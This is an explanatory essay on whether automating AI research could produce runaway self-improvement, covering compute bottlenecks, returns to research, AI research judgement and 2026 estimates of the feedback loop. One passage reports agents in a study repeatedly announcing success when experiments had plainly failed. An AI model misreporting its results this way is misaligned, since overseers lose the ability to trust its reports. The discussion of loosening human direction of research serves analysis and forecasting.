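A runaway ends as software nears the limit of what it can do with a fixed stock of chips, because r then falls below 1. At the limit, r is zero and further research no longer improves the software.

Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above human level. Humans were the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and are probably not the most intelligent beings possible. Human abilities also vary widely, with no sign of a ceiling. And companies will probably train the first fully automated AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses between birth and adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist. However, a brain is very different from a data centre, so engineers may not be able to match the brain's efficiency on existing chips.

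If the limit is fixed, runaway improvement is more likely the sooner AI takes over the research. People will have used up fewer of the easy improvements by then, so r is more likely to be above 1.

Some limits apply to the speed of progress rather than to capability. Researchers can solve some problems only in sequence, and hardware can run only so fast. Ord expects accelerating growth to end when the generation time can't get any shorter. Progress could then continue for a while at a very high rate without accelerating further.

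The distance to the limit would greatly affect what AI could eventually do but would change the timing surprisingly little. In the 22-author paper's calculation, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes just under 18 months and a millionfold gain takes about 19. Real progress would slow as it neared either limit, so the last few doublings would take longer than the formula implies. Even so, people might have only weeks to act once they could tell whether the limit was a thousandfold or a millionfold gain.

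## Whether research can speed up without more computing power

A runaway driven by software alone has to happen on the chips a company already has. AI might supply as many researchers as the company wants, but they would still need compute to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation leaves this problem out, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves it for future research.

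In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software explosion. Researchers can't work out from first principles which changes will improve a model, so they have to run experiments. AI systems doing research could make those experiments less wasteful, but eventually no waste would be left. New ideas would keep getting harder to find, and progress would slow. These AI systems also run on chips, so a company that wants more of them may have to take chips away from experiments.

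### Where laboratories' compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

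Besides experiments, the rest of the money pays for synthetic data, which is training material that AI models generate, and for models that the companies never release. The figures measure dollars, and experiments probably get fewer calculations per dollar than a final run, because chips sit idle when experiments crash or need debugging. OpenAI's total comes from investor documents that included projections for the last months of the year. Still, finding out what works clearly costs these companies far more than the final run. AI researchers who needed fewer experiments could free up a lot of compute, but the companies presumably wouldn't spend so much on experiments if they could easily do without them.

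### A thousand times the researchers on the same chips

The elasticity of substitution measures how far extra researchers can make up for missing chips. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and a laboratory responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the laboratory barely changes the mix, the elasticity is close to zero, which suggests that researchers and compute are of little use without each other.

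Economists often assume that this elasticity, σ (sigma), stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. With equal weights on compute and labour, research effort is then:

effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In this example, compute and labour both start at 1, and labour then increases a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and effort is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0005), or just under 2. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and effort is about 266. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute times labour, which gives about 32.

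| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

Below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps how fast research can go, however many researchers are added. At 1 or above there is no such cap, but runaway improvement still requires research effort to grow faster than new ideas get harder to find.

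Equal weights may also overstate labour's contribution. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. If that share measures compute's contribution to research, and the elasticity is 1, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort only tenfold. The returns to research, r, would then have to exceed 3, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate on fixed chips. Their central estimates from counting papers, between 1.2 and 1.9, are well below that.

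They also tried measuring research inputs directly, using the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and compute 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. Those rates imply an r of about 0.96, even further from 3. This calculation leaves out the work of academics and other companies whose ideas OpenAI used, so the true r could be higher.

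### What the laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee between 2014 and 2024, as wages changed relative to the rental price of chips. With raw compute as the input, their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that chips wouldn't hold back runaway improvement.

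They then measured compute as the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. This gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of these large experiments also rises.

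The two versions give different results because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Suppose that wages double, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and frontier training runs become a thousand times larger. Relative to wages, a calculation is now 20 times cheaper, but a frontier experiment is 50 times more expensive. Suppose also that a laboratory's spending on compute has grown faster than its spending on staff. If the laboratory needs calculations, it has replaced labour with compute as compute became cheaper. If it needs frontier experiments, it has kept buying them despite their rising price, as you would expect if its researchers couldn't work without them.

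Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The data for raw compute are better, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Choosing a different constant fraction wouldn't change the estimated elasticity. But if the true fraction changed over the decade, this could badly distort the second estimate, because the assumption amounts to holding the number of frontier experiments constant. The first estimate depends on how compute prices are calculated. Another method reduces it to 0.89, which is below the threshold, although with equal weights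 the ceiling would still be more than 300 times today's effort.

I would not use either number in a forecast.

  Their disagreement is more useful, because it shows how much depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

### Smaller, better-chosen and cheaper experiments

Economists mostly estimate the elasticity in other industries at below 1. For American manufacturing it is about 0.7, which would limit the speed-up in AI research to roughly sixfold. Davidson considers manufacturing a poor guide because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of trying an idea on a small model first, and because economists' data cover modest changes in the ratio of workers to machines, not a millionfold increase in workers.

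Researchers could learn more from a fixed stock of chips by running small experiments. If trials a thousandth the size of a frontier run reliably predict full-size results, a lab can run a thousand informative trials with the compute for one full-sized experiment. Better researchers also waste fewer trials, since they pick more promising ideas and stop failing runs early. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that researchers' skill matters, which the standard formula ignores by counting only the number of workers.

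Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This helps less if the experiments have to use models nearly as capable as the laboratory's best. The laboratory can use the same method to train a more capable final model on the same chips, and experiments on models close to that one take as much compute as before.

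Davidson replies that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. In the LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, he also accepted a commenter's point that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, though he thought this point was weaker against the near-frontier version of the objection.

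Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. Within that range, chips matter much more late in an acceleration than early on. With equal weights on labour and compute, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 6-fold at the low end and 10-fold at the high end. A 100,000-fold increase raises it 20-fold at the low end and 316-fold at the high end. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year, but he calls these numbers very tentative.

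### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Davidson's argument about the past ten years assumes that researchers kept finding better algorithms at a steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Earlier work estimated that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from a small model to measure how much each contributed, and found that all those they tested together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

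They then trained models of different sizes using two designs, the Transformer and the LSTM, an older type of network. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from needing about 8 times less compute than the LSTM at a modest level of performance to 29 times less at a higher one. Extending this trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350 times. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

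A company could therefore appear to make steady algorithmic progress without discovering anything. If it kept the same modern design and only scaled up its training runs at the historical rate, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year. The rise would stop if the company's stock of chips stopped growing. This dependence on scale adds to the doubts about estimates of r and undermines Davidson's reply about near-frontier experiments.

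Small experiments also look less reliable. A method that helps only at scale may seem barely worthwhile, or even harmful, in a small trial, so a laboratory could discard an advance as important as the Transformer without knowing it. Josephson (2025) likewise argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest past advances depended on large amounts of compute, but a critic in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that his experiments tested only one such advance.

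The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. Their 350-fold figure is a long extrapolation and is sensitive to the exact slope of the LSTM's curve. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning and long reasoning became major sources of progress.

Another reply is that researchers found algorithms suited to large training runs because compute was growing. A laboratory that expects to have ten times as many chips next year has good reason to look for methods that work at that scale, and less reason to get more out of its old chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for different methods. They might find many, but the historical record can't show how many, because compute grew throughout it.

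Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats each level of compute as opening a new pool of possible algorithms. If compute were frozen, researchers would gradually exhaust the one pool they had. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, the paper estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, rather than every 7, if training runs had stayed at one small size. But today's training runs are much larger and may have opened a much richer pool than earlier runs did. Scale-dependence could therefore make runaway improvement with fixed compute more or less likely, and it makes past rates of progress a poor guide.

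### Better data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience in the field that better data explains a large part of recent gains. He makes an exception for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, although that also depends heavily on good data. He thinks most changes to model design have had tiny effects compared with better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality may account for most software progress.

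In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They measured this with fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, so the relative gains from data and recipes might be different for coding or research.

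The ratio might also differ for large models. Small models have little capacity to spare and benefit a lot from careful filtering, whereas a frontier model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han add that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which their small runs couldn't show.

If data does drive most progress, it is unclear whether runaway improvement could happen with a fixed supply of chips. Automated researchers could try thousands of data filters on small models and keep the ones that worked. But most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from filtering that archive will run out. AI systems can generate new data, but only by using chips that could otherwise run experiments.

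### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical statistics. They propose measuring how much software progress comes from data, which Patel and Han have now done at small scale. If data accounts for most software progress at the frontier too, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely.

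They also want to know how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of Transformers and LSTMs gives a partial answer, but it covers old designs and very small models. A proper test would need as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

Their most direct proposal is to randomly assign researchers different amounts of compute and compare how much each group discovers. If groups with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements, compute would be a weak constraint. A short trial might still miss improvements that only show up at scale, so researchers would have to test the most successful ideas in larger runs. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity, but nobody seems to have published one yet.

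## Whether AI can choose what is worth researching

A laboratory's choice of experiments matters more when chips are scarce. Suppose it has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. If one in five of its researchers' ideas works, it gets 20 improvements. If it instead tested an AI system's ideas, and one in 50 worked, it would get two improvements and would need ten times as many chips to get 20.

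Research judgement therefore largely determines whether AI-assisted research leads to human-directed acceleration or runaway improvement. If AI systems never acquire it, people will still have to do part of the work, and by Amdahl's law that part will limit how fast research can go. Laboratories would lose their main technical reason for keeping people in charge of the research if AI systems did acquire it.

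### From set tasks to chosen goals

Anthropic describes how its employees' responsibilities grow with experience. New staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced staff are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and choose their own method. The most senior staff choose the goals.

Claude is already very good at tasks that people set for it. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't imply similar gains in real training runs, but the comparison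 between models is fair.

Claude can often find its own method too, once someone has decided that a problem is worth solving. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. In about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting, work that would normally have taken two or three days. On the most open-ended tasks that staff give it, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude did the grading.

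### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than choosing a goal, such as deciding what to try after an experiment. To test Claude on these decisions, Anthropic found 129 moments in real working sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

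The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, a model that won 64% of the time in the first and 20% in the second would beat the researcher overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's choices were poor. Such a model could still be a useful adviser, but someone would need the judgement to know when to listen to it.

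With 129 moments, the margin of error on each score is about eight percentage points, so the models have probably improved, but it is hard to say by how much. The judge also had to guess where the model's proposal would have led, because nobody tried it. Every decision came from an investigation that a person had already chosen to start.

### Research with a score

Anthropic's most impressive results come from problems where an idea's success can be measured numerically. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the April 2026 safety project in which Claude agents designed every experiment. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, a task that resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Their score was the share they recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on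 correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents working in parallel recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favored the agents because they worked 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

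One of the agents' best methods then failed to transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved results by half a point, which could easily be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get the most out of the method, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models the agents worked with.

The agents chose their own methods, and some succeeded with approaches the researchers had expected to fail. But they did much better when each started from a different assigned direction. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few approaches.

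In a related experiment four months later, human direction no longer seemed to help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each behaviour without making the model less capable. For seven of the behaviours, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed methods and had up to eight hours for each idea.

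The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while the ideas of six researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the six researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' figure for each behaviour is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

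They also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas brought no improvement. This doesn't quite contradict the April result, because the April agents benefited from having different starting points, while each of these runs began from a single idea. The August agents also used a newer model and had all read a survey of earlier research, so even the unguided runs drew on human ideas.

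The August methods transferred better than the April one. They worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. So the people who picked a varied set of benchmarks did an important part of the research before the agents began.

### Improving something people have already improved

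Having a score is not enough if the easy improvements are gone. METR (2026) tested agents on NanoGPT, which volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. It measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up training in a project that had already cut it from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, and made training about 1.5% faster. GPT-5.5 was second, with a horizon of $2,300 and a speedup of about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains were only noise. METR values all the human work on the project at roughly $250,000.

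The horizons depend heavily on METR's estimate that each 1% of speed-up takes $2,500 of human labour. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if the true cost is $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000.

The agents' experiments are more revealing than the dollar figures. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, mostly different combinations of the same few settings. The project's maintainer would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas and particularly liked a faster way of loading data. But he or she described the agents as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Human contributors more often made changes that would also help other models.

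Newer models may explore more boldly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. Working out the rules of a game is very different from inventing a training method, but both require an agent to try more than small variations on what it already has.

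### Research without a score

Much research has no numerical score to improve. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked AI agents to take four machine learning projects from an initial idea to a finished paper. Three failed. The agents repeatedly announced success when an experiment had plainly gone wrong. They also went ahead with one comparison even though the existing method was performing 95% below its known level, which made the result meaningless. The fourth project became a paper at a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

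Those agents used models from 2025. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with Claude Opus 4.8 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents could not have found the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra money for chips.

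The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One grader called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, and their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. But they tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the method it had been asked to find could not exist.

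The two agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more time would probably not have helped much. Unlike Trehan and Chopra's agents, they reported their negative results honestly, so one part of scientific judgement may have improved.

A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same failures. But two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues, who include Arvind Narayanan, acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway improvement is near. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

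People chose the question here, and the agents still failed to find a good way to answer it. Claude's high success rate on open-ended engineering therefore doesn't show that it has mastered equally open-ended research.

### Is progress mostly perspiration?

Anthropic argues that AI can speed up research even without good judgement. It quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and says that AI systems can increasingly supply the perspiration.

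The history of NanoGPT allows a rough check. METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the project's 82 records between them. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Once they had a good idea, carrying it out was usually quick, and one late record took only ten minutes.

The contributors and METR's agents both tried idea after idea in search of one that worked, which Anthropic could say is what it means by perspiration. The agents had 32 high-end chips each and found very little, but the contributors seem to have chosen better things to try. One contributor usually began by looking at the test data or inside the trained model for something odd, such as a number stuck at zero, and worked out a hypothesis from there.

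Progress was much cheaper when contributors could borrow ideas. Most of the early records used techniques that other people had already invented, and each 1% of speed-up cost about $200 in labour. METR estimates, very roughly, that an original improvement takes eight times as much effort per 1% as a borrowed one. Hard work can therefore produce a lot of progress while there are good ideas to borrow, but it depends on someone having come up with those ideas.

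Evidence from the wider history of AI is mixed on where progress comes from. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest it comes from a few big ideas, such as the Transformer, while Patel and Han's suggest it comes from better data, which can take a lot of patient filtering.

Anthropic's estimate that setting direction makes up less than 10% of research work is also weak evidence about how much direction matters. If a researcher spends five hours choosing a project and Claude spends 95 hours carrying it out, a bad choice wastes all 100 hours. Anthropic is probably right that AI can do most of the work, but that doesn't mean it can produce most of the progress by itself.

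### Whether training can teach judgement

Anthropic also suggests, more boldly, that judgement may be just another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. People once doubted that language models could explain why a joke is funny or work out what somebody else believes, and the models learned to do both. Many researchers expect something similar with judgement. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 described a path from better coding to autonomous research. One thought that a model that was really good at coding would already be most of the way to autonomous research.

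The rejected papers offer some support for this view. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, so models may be better at recognising bad research than at avoiding it. If so, a company could train its agents by rewarding them for work that AI reviewers approve of. But Kirgis and colleagues had only bad papers to test the reviewers on, so they can't tell whether the reviewers can distinguish good papers from bad ones or would have rejected anything. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

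The opposing view is that judgement is slow to learn because feedback on it is rare and late. A research direction may take months or years to pay off, and by then it is hard to tell which decision was responsible. Published papers are also a poor guide because they mostly leave out failures. Trehan and Chopra point out that a model trained on them is given few examples of a sensible idea that didn't work, or of a researcher deciding to abandon one.

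Asking experts would produce faster feedback, but experts disagree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), safety research has a worse problem because both people and AI systems are likely to miss some errors. Training a model on judgements that miss errors could teach it to make its mistakes more convincing.

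A rich company could still buy a lot of feedback. Running 10,000 projects like those in Kirgis and colleagues' test, at $3,000 each, would cost $30 million, plus the chips for experiments. If an expert needed two days to grade each project, grading them all would take 80 people about a year. That is expensive, but much less than the $500 million that a frontier training run already costs. Finding 80 people who know enough about 10,000 different questions would be harder than paying them.

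Companies are also collecting the failures that published papers leave out. Anthropic could build its next-step test only because it had records of researchers taking a wrong direction and then correcting it. Similar records could be used as training data, and would be most useful for decisions whose results appear within hours or days. AI will therefore probably get better at choosing the next experiment well before it gets better at choosing which problems deserve a year of work.

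### A test that would settle it

None of these experiments let AI systems choose their own goals and then measured how good the choices turned out to be. A company could do this by splitting a fixed supply of chips between projects that its researchers choose and projects that AI systems choose. The same agents would carry out both sets, and the graders would not know who had chosen each project. After several months, the company would count how many projects in each set had improved a full-sized model.

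The test would have to be large. If 20% of the researchers' projects and 10% of the AI systems' projects succeeded, the company would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the AI systems chose as well as the researchers across several areas of research, people would no longer be needed to set direction. If the AI systems still chose much worse after several generations of models, even as the agents got better at carrying out projects, poor judgement about what to research would look like a lasting obstacle to runaway improvement.

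## How strong the feedback is now

Nobody has published a test like that, so estimates of the loop's current strength rely on rougher figures. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put the available figures into their growth condition and found the feedback too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. Two of them wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and a first draft. Its arithmetic is simple, but it shows which figures the answer depends on.

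### What one more ECI point has to add

The calibration starts from returns to research of 1, meaning that research effort has to double every time algorithmic efficiency doubles to keep progress at a steady pace. Each year, algorithms for training language models became about three times as efficient, while staff and chips also grew about threefold.

Across past models, the ECI score rose by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

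Almost nobody knows how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so researchers calculate how much it would have to add for AI alone to keep up the pace. One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and those points would have to double research effort, which is about 15% per point (1/6.5, with growth compounded continuously). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

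Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had multiplied their output by four. Over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16), a little over half of what the condition requires. The comparison is rough because the staff were rating Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

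The 9% is also an average, but the condition depends on how much the latest point adds. If uplift had risen from 1 to 1.5 over the first eight points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last eight, the average would still be 9%, but the second half would have added about 12% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

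The October 2026 polls at Anthropic suggest the same. Staff put their uplift at about 12. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they gave a few months earlier, when using Mythos 5. If the newer model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, that doubling meets the condition of 15% per point. If the gap is nine points, the gain is only about 8% per point, which does not meet it.

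### Assumptions that would change the answer

The top row of this table shows the published calibration. The other rows are calculations made for this reference, and each changes only the assumption listed in that row.

| Assumption | Needed per point | Achieved per point | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 15% | 9% | No |
| Algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 13% | 9% | No |
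| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% | Yes |
| Algorithms and research inputs both grow 10-fold a year | 15% | 9% | No |
| Uplift is twofold | 15% | 4% | No |
| Labour makes up a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | No |

The tenfold figure is plausible. It comes from a 2026 estimate that covers every kind of software improvement, while the threefold figure covers only pre-training. But the calibration should then use research inputs from the same recent period, which may also have grown much faster than threefold. If both grew tenfold, the returns to research would again be 1 and the loop would fail the test as before.

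The bottom row matters most. Cunningham and colleagues warn that uplift on human tasks overstates the rise in total research effort, because research needs more than labour. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift raises the total only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. The loop would then fail even if algorithms improved tenfold a year.

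In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, arguing that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The published calibration implies that it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger. But if labour counts for a third of research effort, the loop would have to be about 5 times stronger with a fourfold uplift and about 11 times stronger with a twofold uplift. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how much weight to give labour and how far to trust the staff polls.

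Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an estimate that doesn't rely on polls. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one more ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more inference compute. If a company spends a fifth of its research budget on running AI researchers, a point then adds 3% to 6% to total effort. For a point to add 15%, inference would have to take about half the budget at the top of the 15% to 30% range, and more than the whole budget at the bottom. No laboratory publishes this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, and say the research behind the trade-off is out of date.

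The calibration leaves out feedback from revenue that buys chips and from models becoming cheaper to run, both of which would strengthen the loop. But if better algorithms help mainly in large training runs, doubling efficiency on fixed chips may add fewer than 4.5 points.

### Code, polls and computing bills

Anthropic's figures for code have risen fastest. Anthropic says that Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. This careful measure covers only lines that went into production, and some of the remainder comes from automatic tools rather than people. The company's leaders, who also count scripts and experimental code, have put Claude's share at 90% or more.

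But the share of code that AI writes can approach 100% without research getting much faster. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer is a closer measure of speed, although the company says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may write longer code than a person would, or code that nobody would have bothered to write. The 52-fold speed-up of training code can't go into the calibration either, because it is a score on a fixed exercise.

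Polls at least address the right question, which is how much researchers produce with AI compared with what they would produce without it. In the March poll, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams made this comparison for projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many people may not have thought hard about the question.

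People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. The tools have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of present speeds, but METR's research also found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey had too few respondents, and its questions had framing problems and were not detailed enough.

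METR's 2026 survey of technical workers produced estimates of 1.4-fold to twofold, well below those at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff may have benefited from stronger models and more practice, or they may have been more optimistic. METR's survey also relied on self-reports, so it can't show which explanation is right.

OpenAI has published a figure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own work. In July 2026 the company said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, 90% of the research compute would still be going to other things. The increase shows that OpenAI came to think AI coding should get a much larger share of its research compute, but not how much research that produced.

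### Whether models are improving faster

Measuring the models themselves avoids most of these problems. If AI is speeding up research, new models should gain capability faster than before.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in a comparison period beginning in March 2024. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the figure may be lower with other companies included because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.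 METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up was nearer 1.3 or 3.

The acceleration is also much clearer in models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing an unchanged pace apart from a single jump at Mythos, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. The estimates have also risen quickly. The system card, or technical report, that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September implied a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for its Haiku model implied about 1.7.

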